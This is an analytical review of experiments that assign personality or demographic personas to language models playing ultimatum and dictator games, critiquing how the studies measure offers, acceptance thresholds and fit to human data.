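Ferraz and colleagues report that "AI agents" made equal offers 49.1% of the time, compared with 80.8% for people. The 49.1% is an average over five assigned personas, two of them explicitly exploitative. Leaving out D5 would raise it to 57%. The paper concludes that the models are more selfish by default, but this average doesn't measure how they behave without a persona.

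The study included a condition without a persona, but the paper does not report its result separately. We can work it out by comparing the paper's 2025 and 2026 versions. The 2025 version gives 52.6% equal offers over 203,979 trials, including the baseline, and the 2026 version gives 49.1% over the 169,981 persona trials. The remaining 34,000 or so trials must therefore have produced about 70% equal offers, which is closer to the human figure than to 49% and falls between D2 and D3.

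Even this baseline is not neutral. In their published prompt, Ferraz and colleagues (2025) told the model to avoid all roles and values and to decide "only on expected acceptance and payoff", which states a motive, much like an instruction to maximise earnings.

It is therefore strange that 70% of these proposers chose the equal split while only 17% did at D5, where the person is also out for their own gain. No single expectation about responders explains both results. Proposers who expected many rejections should have chosen the equal split at D5 too, and proposers who expected most responders to accept should have kept €32 at baseline too. Perhaps the models at D5 chose the option that looks selfish without working out whether it would earn more. The prompts also differ in other ways, including the sample answer, so we can't be sure.

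The same calculation gives about 82% acceptance for responders without a persona. This figure is doubtful because the working paper prints the proposer's instructions where the responder's baseline prompt should be. That is probably a copying mistake in the appendix, but if the models did receive that text, they were not responding to an offer.

### How much 400,000 decisions can tell us

The large number of trials makes these results look more certain than they are. Ferraz and colleagues give a margin of error of only 0.2 percentage points for the 49.1%, as if all 169,981 decisions were independent. But each model answered the same few prompts thousands of times, so the results show precisely how it responds to those prompts, but not how it would respond to another description of an equally selfish person. Phelps and Russell varied both their descriptions and the incidental wording, whereas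 Ferraz and colleagues' main experiment used one description per level.

A more cautious approach is to treat each model as a single observation. The correlation between D-level and equal offers was negative for all 17 proposers, meaning that equal offers tended to become rarer as D rose. The correlations, which can range from −1 to 1, averaged −0.64 with a standard error of about 0.07, so the average would probably change little with a different set of models. More selfish descriptions therefore do reduce equal offers, at least with this wording.

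For responders, the correlation between D-level and acceptance averaged +0.09, with a standard error of about 0.12. That is too close to zero to show that selfish descriptions make models accept more or less often. The average excludes five models that accepted every offer at every level, because a correlation can't be calculated when acceptance doesn't vary.

Responders reacted to the personas, but different models reacted in different ways. Qwen 2.5, for example, accepted much less often as D rose, while other models accepted more often. These changes partly cancelled out in the average, so the D-level by itself explained only 4.0% of the variation in responders' choices. Differences in how models reacted to the D-levels explained another 26.0%, and differences between models unrelated to the persona explained 42.0%.

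GPT-5.1 also accepted every offer, whatever its D-level. GPT-4.1 switched between accepting and rejecting with no regular pattern.

### Do selfish people accept or reject?

Ferraz and colleagues contradict themselves about the human responders. In their introduction, they write that people high in D are more willing to accept €8, and they predict the same for the models. In their results, they describe these people as rejecting more often.

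The original study supports the second version. Hilbig and Thielmann count acceptance as the prosocial choice and find that people high in D make fewer prosocial choices in all eight games. In the ultimatum game, a one-standard-deviation increase in D cut the odds of accepting by about 60%. Acceptance fell by 76 percentage points from Ferraz and colleagues' lowest human group to their highest.

D includes a willingness to hurt others as well as greed, so people high in D may reject the offer and lose €8 because the proposer then loses €32. Hilbig and Thielmann point out that greed gives a responder a reason to accept, while a desire to retaliate gives them a reason to reject. They therefore also used a game in which the responder can take money away from an unfair proposer at no cost to themselves. People high in D were more likely to do so.

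The persona descriptions contain a similar conflict. The €8 gives the D5 person a reason to accept, but they may also enjoy the proposer's loss, which is a reason to reject. The D1 person values fairness, which is a reason to refuse a lopsided offer, but also values cooperation and avoids harming others, which are reasons to accept. Only the D3 person has little reason to reject, because they do what seems rational and don't set out to hurt anyone.

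This would explain why the models' acceptance peaked at D3 and why five models rejected the offer more than half the time at D1. Guo's fair-minded GPT-4 responders were also stricter than his selfish ones. A direct test would be to count how many of the justifications for rejections at D5 mention making the proposer lose money. Ferraz and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could do this.

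Ferraz and colleagues conjecture that safety training makes models resist the most selfish descriptions, but they mainly favor a different explanation, that personality has less influence when the payoffs are explicit. A responder can see that €8 is more than nothing, whereas a proposer has to guess what the responder will do. Psychologists call the general idea the strong situation hypothesis. Ferraz and colleagues cite Cooper and Withey's *The Strong Situation Hypothesis* (2009) in support, but that paper examined the research on people and found that the evidence fell short of the claim.

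### Telling responders what their personality implies

A follow-up experiment helps decide between the two explanations. Ferraz and colleagues gave five of the models "strong" prompts, which spelled out what each D-level meant for the player's role. In these prompts, the low-D responder had a strong sense of justice and felt compelled to punish greed, even at a cost, while the high-D responder considered punishment irrational and knew that €8 was better than nothing.

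Among proposers, the average correlation between D-level and equal offers went from −0.57 to −0.70. Among responders, the correlation between D-level and acceptance went from −0.29 to +0.46, so selfish personas now accepted offers more often than fair personas did.

The strong prompts made the payoffs even more explicit, yet the responders' choices depended more on the persona. We would expect the opposite if explicit payoffs weaken the influence of personality. A possible explanation is that the original descriptions gave responders conflicting motives, and the strong prompts specified which motive should take priority.

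The drawback of this clarity is that the strong prompts nearly dictate the answer. The D5 prompt states that the responder cares only about its own outcome, that rejecting means getting nothing, and that taking €8 is objectively better, so only acceptance fits. As with Horton's stated motives, a model's compliance is little evidence of what it associates with a selfish character.

If the aim was to imitate people, it was also a mistake for the strong prompts to instruct high-D responders to accept, because people high in D reject more often. With the original descriptions, the five models' average correlation was −0.29, very close to the human figure of −0.31. With the strong prompts, all five models' acceptance rates moved further from those of people.

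Ferraz and colleagues call this a paradox, because the models became more sensitive to personality and less human-like at the same time. It is less puzzling given that the strong prompts match the mistaken account of selfish people in the paper's introduction, so a model that followed them was bound to differ from people. The close match before the change may be partly luck, since Ferraz and colleagues had chosen some of these five models for their resemblance to people.

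### Different reasons for the same choice

Each model also wrote a sentence or two to justify its decision. Between D1 and D5, the share of justifications containing "fairness" fell from 89% to 9%, and the share containing "cooperation" fell from 62% to 0.2%. The share containing "gain" rose from 30% to 73%, and "high" rose from 4% to 72%. The responders' language changed as steadily as the proposers', although their acceptance rate rose, then fell, and ended only 6.5 points higher. Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the prompts changed what the responders said without changing their motives.

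Some of this language probably comes from the prompt. The D1 description contains the words "fairness" and "cooperation", and the top of the scale is labeled "high". Ferraz and colleagues count "high" as a word of self-interest, but a model that writes "my high D-factor" is only repeating the label it was given.

The models also had to write their decision before the justification, so the justification could not have influenced the decision. Some models may have reasoned privately before answering, but the analysis covers only the justifications. These therefore look more like explanations after the fact than a record of how the models decided.

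Even if the stated reasons were accurate, they would not conflict with the choices, because different motives can lead to the same decision. A cooperative responder might accept so that both players get something, while a ruthless one might accept for the €8. To find out whether a persona changes the motive, we need a game in which these motives lead to different choices. Hilbig and Thielmann's game with free punishment would be a good candidate, because a cooperative responder should leave the proposer's money alone, while one who enjoys other people's losses should take it.

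### What a single offer can hide

Every responder in this experiment faced the same offer, 20% of the sum. A responder who accepts has an acceptance threshold of 20% or lower, and one who rejects has a higher threshold. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the €8 offer is worth 8 − 24α, so an acceptance shows only that α is at most one third.

A persona could therefore raise a model's threshold from 2% to 18% without changing any of its answers. This could easily have happened here, since most of the models that Araujo and Uhlig tested had average thresholds below 20% even without a persona. The five models that accepted every offer may have become stricter or more lenient in ways that an offer of €8 could not reveal.

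Finding the threshold requires varying the offer. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) presents every whole-number offer from 1 up to just under half the sum, for several different sums. With €40, that would mean 19 offers instead of one. Its prompts are meant to induce an emotion instead of assigning a personality. Most of the models rejected unfair offers more often after prompts meant to induce sadness or disgust, as people do in similar experiments. The prompts changed the responders' choices even though the payoffs were just as explicit as in Ferraz and colleagues' game, but the models may have learned the human pattern from the many published descriptions of it.

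## Personality-trait prompts and the lowest offer a responder accepts

Ferraz and colleagues fixed the offer at 20%, but two other experiments varied it, one using personality traits as personas and the other using the measured profiles of real people. Both recorded how often a model accepted each offer, so the lowest offer it accepts must be derived from these rates.

### From acceptance rates to a threshold

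Suppose a model with some persona sees each of these offers out of $10 fifty times. The numbers are invented.

| Offer | $1 | $2 | $3 | $4 | $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 0% | 10% | 40% | 80% | 100% |

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the threshold, or "switching point", as the lowest offer that the model accepts more than half the time. That threshold is $4 here.

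This rule is coarse because it places the switch only above $3 and no higher than $4, a range that covers very different attitudes. Solving the Fehr-Schmidt threshold for α gives α = s / (1 − 2s), which is 0.75 for a threshold of 30% and 2 for one of 40%. The rule can also miss a real change. If another persona raised acceptance of the $3 offer from 40% to 49%, the switching point would still be $4.

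If the same table instead comes from fifty different people who each answered every offer once, then 10% of them have a threshold of $2, 30% have $3, 40% have $4 and 20% have $5, for an average of $3.70. So a gradual rise in acceptance can come from one inconsistent responder or from many consistent responders with different thresholds.

Instead of using the table, a researcher can ask for the smallest amount a responder would accept. Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, put this question to language models and compared the answers with those of 5,291 people, mostly students who played on MobLab, a platform for classroom experiments. The people's average minimum was $34.90 out of $100 and the median was $40, so at least half of them would have turned down $39. Yet 81% of the human responders in Ferraz and colleagues' comparison accepted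 an offer of 20%. These were different people, and many in both groups played for no money, but the way of asking may also matter. Someone who states a minimum of $40 might still accept an actual offer of $30. It is therefore safer to compare a model's stated minimum with people's stated minimums, and its acceptance rates with their acceptance rates.

### Responders with Big Five traits

Psychologists often describe personality with five broad traits, known as the Big Five. *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025) defines them roughly like this:

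- Openness: being imaginative, curious and intellectually engaged.
- Conscientiousness: being organised, self-disciplined and reliable.
- Extraversion: being outgoing, energetic and assertive.
- Agreeableness: being compassionate, cooperative, trusting and kind.
- Neuroticism: being prone to negative emotions such as anxiety and anger.

Agreeableness is obviously relevant to how someone responds to an offer, but openness isn't, so prompting a model to play a very open person doesn't clearly indicate whether it should accept $2 out of $10.

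In *Assessing Social Alignment*, Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024) tested both traits on seven models that are now old: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. The prompts described a person using a list of adjectives from the high or low end of the trait, without naming the trait or giving a score, and a qualifier set the strength. Level 9 applied "extremely" to every adjective on the high list, level 6 applied "a bit" to the same adjectives, level 5 described the person as neither high nor low, and level 1 applied "extremely" to every adjective on the low list. Each responder accepted or rejected offers out of $10, with 50 trials for every combination of level and offer.

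GPT-4's 25,300 trials are exactly the number needed to test eleven offers, from $0 to $10, with five traits at nine levels each plus a baseline. So the researchers seem to have run all five traits, although they report only the two they could compare with a human result.

Without a personality prompt, GPT-3.5 rejected more offers than people do, while GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted more. The other four models came closer to the human rates, but they switched from mostly rejecting to mostly accepting much more abruptly as the offer grew. We would expect this from asking one responder the same question fifty times. The human acceptance rate rises gradually at least partly because it combines people with different thresholds.

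Zakazov and colleagues show acceptance by offer and trait level as colour maps, and summarise them with a regression:

acceptance = Θ(level) + Θ(offer) × offer + c

Here the offer is a share of the sum, c is a constant, and each trait level has its own Θ (theta), which measures how much that level adds to acceptance regardless of the offer. We find the threshold by setting acceptance to one half and solving for the offer. A level that adds 0.1 to acceptance lowers the threshold by 0.1 / Θ(offer). For example, if each extra dollar out of ten raises acceptance by 10 percentage points, Θ(offer) is 1 and the persona has the same effect as one extra dollar.

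This summary averages a trait's effect over all the offers, including generous ones that nearly every responder accepts. If a persona raises a sharp threshold from $2 to $3, the answer changes for only one of the eleven offers, so average acceptance falls by 1/11, or about 9 points. An effect that looks small in the regression can therefore be a large change in the lowest offer the responder accepts.

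More agreeable personas accepted more offers in all seven models, and more open personas accepted fewer. Zakazov and colleagues compare these results with a 2007 dissertation by Mehta, in which agreeable people were also more likely to accept unfair offers, but so were open people.

Acceptance also did not change steadily with the level of the trait, except in GPT-4. For example, GPT-4o-mini's acceptance broke its upward trend for agreeableness between levels 5 and 7. Some of these dips may be noise, because each point on the colour maps comes from only 50 trials. Even so, raising a persona's trait by one level may not change a responder's tolerance as intended.

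When Zakazov and colleagues gave the models a 300-item personality questionnaire, the models' scores followed the trait levels assigned in the prompts. A persona can therefore produce the intended scores on a personality test and still accept or reject money in a way that doesn't fit the human evidence. Many researchers check their personas with questionnaires alone, so they could miss this mismatch.

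### How solid is the human comparison?

The reversal on openness is only as convincing as the finding that open people accept more. Chowdhury, Rangaswamy and Kolte (2026), in *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders*, reviewed 31 studies of human responders. They link agreeableness and extraversion to accepting unfair offers and neuroticism to rejecting them, but they do not list openness as a factor. Nguyen, Koenigs and colleagues (2011), in *Trustworthiness and Negative Affect Predict Economic Decision-Making*, compared the Big Five traits of 129 adults who responded in different ways, and the predictors named in their title don't include openness either.

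The human results conflict even for agreeableness. *Proposal Allocation Ratio as a Moderator of Interpersonal Responsibility Effects* suggests that they conflict because many experiments include offers that most people respond to in the same way, whatever their personality. Nearly everyone accepts offers of 35% or more and most people reject offers below 20%, so people differ mainly on the offers in between. In a $10 game with whole-dollar offers, only $2 and $3 fall in that range.

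I would therefore put more weight on the agreement between the models than on their disagreement with the human data, which come from one dissertation. Seven models from four developers all treated openness as a reason to reject, which suggests that they learned a similar association from similar text. They may associate curious, intellectually engaged people with principled objections to unfairness, though nobody has tested this explanation.

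Zakazov and colleagues also tried five ways of introducing the personality to GPT-4o-mini. Four told the model to imagine itself as the person, and the fifth asked it to "consider a person" with those qualities. The patterns were largely the same, including the reversal on openness. But in the third-person version, the lowest offer the agreeableness persona accepted was $3 (offers were in whole dollars), which is in the range where people differ most. The change of wording therefore affected the threshold more than the direction of a trait's effect.

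The closest thing to a replication on newer models doesn't settle the question about openness, because it used Big Five prompts only on GPT-4.1, an older model, and only to see how well the personas fitted human players. Jackson and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro prompts such as "Fairness: 4 out of 5" and asked for the minimum acceptable offer. The prompts covered five economic traits: altruism, fairness, risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust. Across ten roles in several games, including both roles in the ultimatum game, each newer model's pattern of trait effects closely resembled GPT-4.1's, with correlations from 0.83 to 0.88. The researchers turned off the newer models' reasoning to match GPT-4.1, so these models may behave differently in normal use.

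Another experiment, by Sakai and colleagues, used Big Five prompts on GPT-5. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) reports that agreeableness led to cooperation, as it did in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. But the game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do best jointly by cooperating and each is tempted to betray the other. It has no offer to accept or reject, so the experiment doesn't measure the lowest offer a responder would accept.

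### Responders with the profiles of real people

Zakazov and colleagues gave every responder one trait at a time, but real people have many traits at once, in combinations a researcher might not think to invent. In *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025) took their combinations from Econographics, an American survey of 1,000 people whose answers affected how much they earned. The survey yields 21 behavioural indicators for each person, such as altruism, patience, trust, several kinds of risk aversion and the willingness to punish others.

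Kitadai and colleagues created one agent for each of the 1,000 people. The prompt listed the person's indicators as standardised scores, where 0 is the group's average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The prompt also gave the person's age, gender and country, and their score on a three-question test of whether people stop to think instead of giving a tempting wrong answer.

In the published example, the character is a 50-year-old woman in the United States who got one of the three questions right. She scores −0.13 on reciprocity, slightly below average, and 0.82 on antisocial punishment, which would put her above roughly four fifths of the population if the scores follow a bell curve. The prompt explains that higher numbers mean a stronger inclination, but not what each indicator measures. It then tells the model to play "as someone of this personality" and to divide 100 coins worth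 10 cents each. The answer format puts a reason before the numbers, whereas Ferraz and colleagues' format put the decision first.

The researchers ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro with a profile of all 21 indicators, with a profile of only six of them, and with no profile. The human data came from *Evidence of general economic principles of bargaining and trade from 2,000 classroom experiments* (Lin and colleagues, 2020). The simulated responders all judged the same 1,000 offers, sampled from those games.

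Without profiles, GPT-4o's offers centred on about 40 coins, Claude's most common offer was 50, and Gemini almost always offered 40. With profiles, GPT-4o's most common offer moved to 50, and Claude spread its offers more widely below 50, as people do. Gemini's offers moved to 50 and stayed tightly bunched.

The responders changed more. Without profiles, all three models accepted nearly every offer above 20 coins. With profiles, they rejected more low offers, and their acceptance rate rose gradually with the amount offered, much as it does among people.

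Kitadai and colleagues measured the gap between the simulated and human results with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one histogram of offers into the other. Work is the share of players moved multiplied by how far they move, so moving a tenth of the players by 20 coins counts as much as moving a fifth of them by 10. A distance of zero means that the histograms are identical. The distances below are in hundredths.

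| Model and role | No profile | Six indicators | 21 indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, proposer | 1.13 | 0.961 | 0.923 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, proposer | 1.25 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposer | 1.49 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| GPT-4o, responder | 0.289 | 0.137 | 0.090 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, responder | 0.332 | 0.213 | 0.141 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, responder | 0.227 | 0.082 | 0.172 |

With all 21 indicators, the distance for responders fell by 69% in GPT-4o and 58% in Claude, compared with 18% and 13% for proposers. Gemini fits this pattern less well. With all 21 indicators, its distance fell by about a quarter in both roles, and it fell more for responders than for proposers only with the six-indicator version. Kitadai and colleagues suggest that Gemini interprets a long list of traits too literally and so rejects too many offers.

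### Why the responders improved more

Kitadai and colleagues attribute this result to the different tasks of the two roles. A responder only has to judge an existing offer, and the profile contains the attitudes that matter for this, such as reciprocity and the dislike of having less than someone else (Fehr and Schmidt's α). A proposer also has to predict what the responder will reject, but none of the 21 indicators describes what a person expects others to do in this game.

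This makes sense for the full profiles but is less convincing for the short ones. The six indicators were reciprocity, antisocial punishment, two measures of risk aversion, ambiguity aversion and overprecision (being too sure of one's own estimates). They did not include the dislike of having less, yet the distance for responders still fell by 36% to 64%. Perhaps the words "reciprocity" and "punishment" were enough to make the models more likely to reject offers, whatever numbers followed them. Running the same prompts with every score set to 0 would show how much the numbers contribute.

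Variety among the profiles is another likely reason for the improvement in both roles, as variety may have been for Horton and colleagues' mixtures of agents. Kitadai and colleagues set the randomness of the models' answers to zero and gave all 1,000 proposers without a profile the same prompt, so those proposers' offers could hardly have varied as much as human offers do.

Jackson and colleagues tested how much variety alone helps by using traits that should be unrelated to money, such as a fondness for the smell of old books or the amount of milk in one's coffee. They looked for the trait level that best matched each person's choices across several games. Even one irrelevant trait matched those choices substantially better than a prompt that only said "You are a helpful assistant". Adding more irrelevant traits soon stopped improving the match, and with two or more traits, economic traits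 gave the best match. So the content of a persona matters, but comparing a persona prompt with no persona exaggerates the effect of that content.

### Whether the right crowd contains the right people

If one person's lowest acceptable offer is $2 and another's is $4, a simulation that swaps the two thresholds gets both people wrong. The Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real thresholds is still zero, because the two distributions are identical.

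Gemini's proposers came closer to the human data even though their offers varied little from one profile to another. The 1,000 profiles describe different people, but nearly all of the agents offered about 50 coins. The distance from the human data still fell by up to a third, presumably because the cluster of offers moved from 40 to an amount that many people choose.

Kitadai and colleagues could not check individual agents because the indicators and the ultimatum games came from different groups of people. They had no way to know, for instance, what the 50-year-old woman in the example would have offered. They acknowledge this and recommend collecting both kinds of data from the same participants.

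Researchers who have such data, mostly from surveys, find that models simulate individuals much less accurately than groups. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested how well models predict the difference between a person's answer to a question and the average answer. Across four datasets, the predictions accounted for only 2% to 11% of the variation in these differences, and guessing the average answer for everyone was more accurate in all four. People's inconsistency explains only part of this low accuracy, because 61% of the variation was stable in a dataset where participants answered the same questions twice.

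A model can match the distribution of human answers more closely while matching individual people less well. Ahn and colleagues studied a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on people's earlier answers. Its answers to a typical question were 63% as spread out as human ones before fine-tuning and 93% afterwards, but the fine-tuned model captured less than half as much of what made each person's answer to a particular question distinctive.

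More detailed profiles don't necessarily fix this. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), personas built from detailed records of a person scored 0.748 for individual accuracy, compared with 0.746 for personas with only demographic information and 0.629 for random guesses. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), most models' questionnaire scores stayed close to how people score in general, even when the model received the person's true Big Five profile. GPT-4 was the clearest of a few limited exceptions.

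Still, the personas gave the model a little information about each particular person. When Ahn and colleagues matched each person's predictions to someone else in the same study, the share of variation the predictions explained fell from 4.4% to almost nothing.

Jackson and colleagues provide the best evidence from games about individuals, using data from 1,734 people who had each played at least five roles. For each person, they searched for a single persona that would reproduce all of that person's choices. For 448 people, about a quarter, no combination of the five economic traits matched their choices to within an average of 10% of each game's range. For the rest, a good match could partly result from having more than 3,000 combinations to choose from.

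The researchers therefore also hid one game at a time, picked each person's persona from the other games, and used it to predict the hidden choice. The average error was 11% larger than that of a statistical model trained on other people's choices in the hidden game. Using a randomly chosen person's choice as the guess gave an error 43% larger than the model's. The 11% figure is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used whichever number of traits worked best for each game. The test is still useful, because a persona can fail it even when the overall distribution of choices looks right. Four of the five authors have a financial interest in MobLab or Expected Parrot.

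Researchers could test Kitadai and colleagues' profiles in a similar way if the same people filled in the survey and played the ultimatum game. They would use each person's profile to predict the lowest offer that person would accept, then shuffle the profiles among the participants and predict again. If the prediction errors stayed the same, the profiles would only be adding variety.

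## Age, sex, education and occupation as personas in the dictator game

Kitadai and colleagues used profiles that listed attitudes such as reciprocity as well as age and gender. Many personas include only demographic details, for example a married secretary aged 54. If such a persona changes the model's offers, the change may reflect a real difference, because some groups of people do give more than others in experiments. It may also reflect a stereotype that invents a difference, exaggerates a real one or reverses it. To tell which, researchers need data on how members of the group actually play, and few of the persona experiments have any.

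### Sixty invented Americans

In the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave 60 personas to eight open models, all from 2025 or earlier. The personas came from a dataset of fictional people that NVIDIA released in June 2025. NVIDIA based each person's age, sex, education, occupation and home on American population statistics, and language models then wrote a matching description.

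One of these people is Kayla, a married 54-year-old secretary with a high school education. Beyond these demographic facts, her description adds Southern charm, warmth, a meticulous nature and an occasional competitive streak. A warm person sounds generous whatever her job is. A language model added the warmth, perhaps because it associates warmth with secretaries or Southern women. If so, the persona already contained the stereotype before the tested model read it.

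The prompt then described a pot of money, such as $510, and the model could offer the user any share of it. The user could accept or reject the offer, but if they rejected it, the model would keep the whole pot. This is an unusual way to describe a dictator game because the recipient seems to have a choice. But a rejection can't hurt the dictator, so a selfish player should offer nothing.

Cook and colleagues measured the personas' influence with R-squared, the share of the variation in offers that a regression explains. It would be 100% if each persona always made its own fixed offer, and zero if all 60 personas made the same offer on average.

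The main regression covers seven of the eight models, with about 25,000 answers from each. It explained 65% of the variation in answers (R-squared) for Google's Gemma 3, although the paper's text gives 69%. The figure was 6% for Mistral Small 3.2, about 4% for Microsoft's Phi 4 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, 2.5% for Mistral 7B, and about 1% for two versions of Phi 4 that reason before they answer. A regression with this many personas explains a little of the variation by chance, and adjusting for that lowers the figures for the two reasoning models to 0.1% and 0.3%.

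Gemma's 65% isn't entirely due to the personas either, because the regression also included whether the description was in the system prompt or the user's message. Moving it between the two changed Gemma's average offer by 18.5 percentage points, or about $94 of a $510 pot. The same move changed the average offer by 3 points or less in the other six models in that regression. Separate regressions for the two positions still explain 70% and 50% of the variation in Gemma's offers, so the personas clearly affected its offers. For Mistral Small 3.1, which the main regression leaves out, the separate regressions explain only 3% and 5%.

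R-squared measures only how much the personas differ from one another, so it would miss a change that every persona produced equally. Gemma, for example, offered nothing in this game without a persona and usually offered something with one, though often less than the other models did. Without a persona, its explanations referred to "rational self-interest". Perhaps it treats a player with no description as a textbook payoff-maximiser and a player with a name and a job as an ordinary person.

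### What Gemma associated with a degree

Cook and colleagues report that Gemma gave less when the persona had studied business, education or a STEM subject (science, technology, engineering or mathematics). The selfish business graduate is a familiar stereotype, but it is harder to see why an education graduate would keep more money. They don't compare these personas with real graduates, so the result could match how graduates behave, reflect a stereotype or be a coincidence.

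Coincidence is possible because there were only 60 personas. Just a handful would have studied any one subject, and they also differed in age, home town and character. The same problem appears in the paper's appendix, where the estimated effects of being young and of never having married are identical in all eight models listed. That happens when the same personas have both features, so the data can't show which one mattered. The appendix also reports a small positive effect for business, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that business graduates gave less.

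Gemma's offers also varied with the persona's attitude to risk, which Cook and colleagues estimated from the persona's description. For example, an entrepreneur might count as more tolerant of risk than a librarian. But a dictator faces no risk, so a cautious person has no reason to give more or less than a bold one. One explanation is that Gemma responded as if it were playing the ultimatum game, where a cautious proposer might offer more to avoid rejection.

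### An equal split in an accountant's words

The other models mostly kept to their usual near-equal splits but changed the reasons they gave. When Mistral Small 3.1 played Kathleen, an accountant with a graduate degree, it offered 45% of the pot. Its rationale cited her accounting experience and "professional values", and described the offer as a balance between fairness and her stronger position. An experimenter who read only the rationale might conclude that the persona had changed the offer.

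Kathleen's rationale also contains a mistake. It correctly states that she would keep the whole pot after a rejection, but then describes the offer as good because it gives both sides a reason to accept. She doesn't need the other player to accept. Phi 4 made a similar mistake without a persona when it justified a 40% offer on the grounds that people commonly accept offers of 40–50%, which is a finding about the ultimatum game.

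The accept and reject wording in the prompt weakens the paper's interpretation of the near-equal offers. Cook and colleagues chose the dictator game to rule out strategic giving, but that only works if the model treats a rejection as harmless. The wording is so similar to an ultimatum game's that some of the giving may be strategic. Even Gemma, which offered nothing, described its offer in one answer as a bet that the other player would accept "something rather than nothing".

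The personas mattered even less in a second task, in which the model looked for work and accepted or turned down a series of wage offers. They explained about 1% of the variation in Gemma's results on this task. A model that responds strongly to personas in one game may therefore hardly respond to them in another.

### Player or adviser

For several models, the role they had in the game mattered far more than the persona. Cook and colleagues tested this without personas by describing the game in three ways. In one version, the model advised player A. In another, the model itself divided the pot with the user. In the remaining version, it was player A and shared the pot with player B. Adding up the paper's regression estimates gives these offers when the prompt didn't ask for a reason:

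| Model | Advising player A | Dividing with the user | Playing player A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 36% | 44% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 51% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a pot of $510, Mistral Small 3.2 would advise player A to give about $29, but would give about $261 when playing as player A itself. The regression with these three versions explains 85% of the variation in the model's offers, whereas the personas explained about 5%. The comparison is rough because the 85% figure comes from only 120 answers.

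The prompts differed in more than the role. The adviser's prompt ends with a reminder that player A's objective is to get as many points as possible, and neither of the other prompts includes one. The adviser was therefore also given a motive, which earlier experiments on stated motives suggest would have a large effect. Mistral might have offered $29 as player A too if its prompt had included the same reminder. Another possible explanation is that models learned from text in which advisers serve their clients' interests. Araujo and Uhlig's finding that Llama 3.3 offered another AI much less as an adviser than as a player fits this explanation, but Cook and colleagues' design can't separate the effect of the role from that of the motive.

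The two versions in which the model plays are a fairer comparison because neither states a motive. Mistral Small 3.2 gave the user 29% and player B 51%, while Llama 4 Maverick gave the user 20% and player B almost nothing. Training that rewards pleasing the user might explain why Maverick gave the user more, but Mistral did the opposite.

OLMo 2 and Phi 4 recommended giving away about half the pot even when the client wanted as many points as possible. This advice was wrong because player A could keep everything without risk. The models may have responded as if this were the ultimatum game, or their tendency to recommend an equal split may have overridden the instruction.

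### The same payoffs as a currency trade

Cook and colleagues also rewrote the dictator game to disguise it. In the most abstract version, a currency trader holds a position worth $100,000 and may offer it to an institutional buyer at a discount. If the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full market price. The discount corresponds to the dictator's offer, so a selfish trader's best discount is zero.

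Both Llama 4 models recommended no discount. OLMo 2, which usually gave about half the pot, recommended a discount of at most 11%. The models' reasoning often mentioned research on dictator and ultimatum games in the plain version, but did so less in the trading version. Some of the models' usual generosity may therefore come from text about these experiments in their training data.

But people might behave the same way. A person who finds $100,000 to share with a stranger is in a different moral position from a trader who owns an asset and owes the buyer nothing. Cook and colleagues didn't ask people to play the trading version, so the fall in offers doesn't show that the models' concern for fairness is shallower than ours.

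In a milder version, a traveller returns from Japan with yen and can either exchange them at the full rate or sell them to someone at a discount. Phi 4 was hardly affected here. It recommended a discount of about 53%, or $47 for $100 worth of yen. Phi 4's two reasoning versions recommended discounts of 13% and 16%.

The buyer was sometimes an acquaintance and sometimes the traveller's best friend. Cook and colleagues expected the models to give less to an acquaintance, as people do. But in all five models they report, changing the buyer to a best friend moved the discount by about 2 points or less, which is within the range of chance. So the wording probably reduced offers because the question no longer seemed to be about sharing, and closeness mattered little.

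Overall, Cook and colleagues found that rewording the task or adding steering vectors to a model's activations changed offers more reliably than personas did.

### How much the models dislike having more

The paper also uses the offers made without personas to estimate the two parameters of Fehr and Schmidt's formula. It swaps the Greek letters, which makes it easy to misread. Fehr and Schmidt use α for the dislike of having less and β for the dislike of having more. In Cook and colleagues' version, an offer of a share p is worth

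v = (1 − p) − α · max(1 − 2p, 0) − β · max(2p − 1, 0)

The α penalty applies when p is below one half, which is when the dictator ends up with more than the recipient, so the paper's α is what other papers call β.

Cook and colleagues report their estimates as logarithms. After conversion, the dislike of having more than the other player is about 1.5 for Phi 4 and Mistral Small 3.1, 2.3 for Mistral Small 3.2 and 3.7 for OLMo 2. It is 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick, which often kept nearly everything. Gemma has no estimate because its offers never varied. Someone with a value above 1 would throw away one of their own dollars just to be less far ahead, and Fehr and Schmidt rule out such people.

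For comparison, Cook and colleagues give human averages of 0.42 for α, the dislike of having less, and 0.49 for β, the dislike of having more. They cite an earlier version of a meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi, which has averages of 0.426 and 0.290. The latest version, *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (2022), pools 289 estimates from 40 articles and has averages of 0.467 and 0.331.

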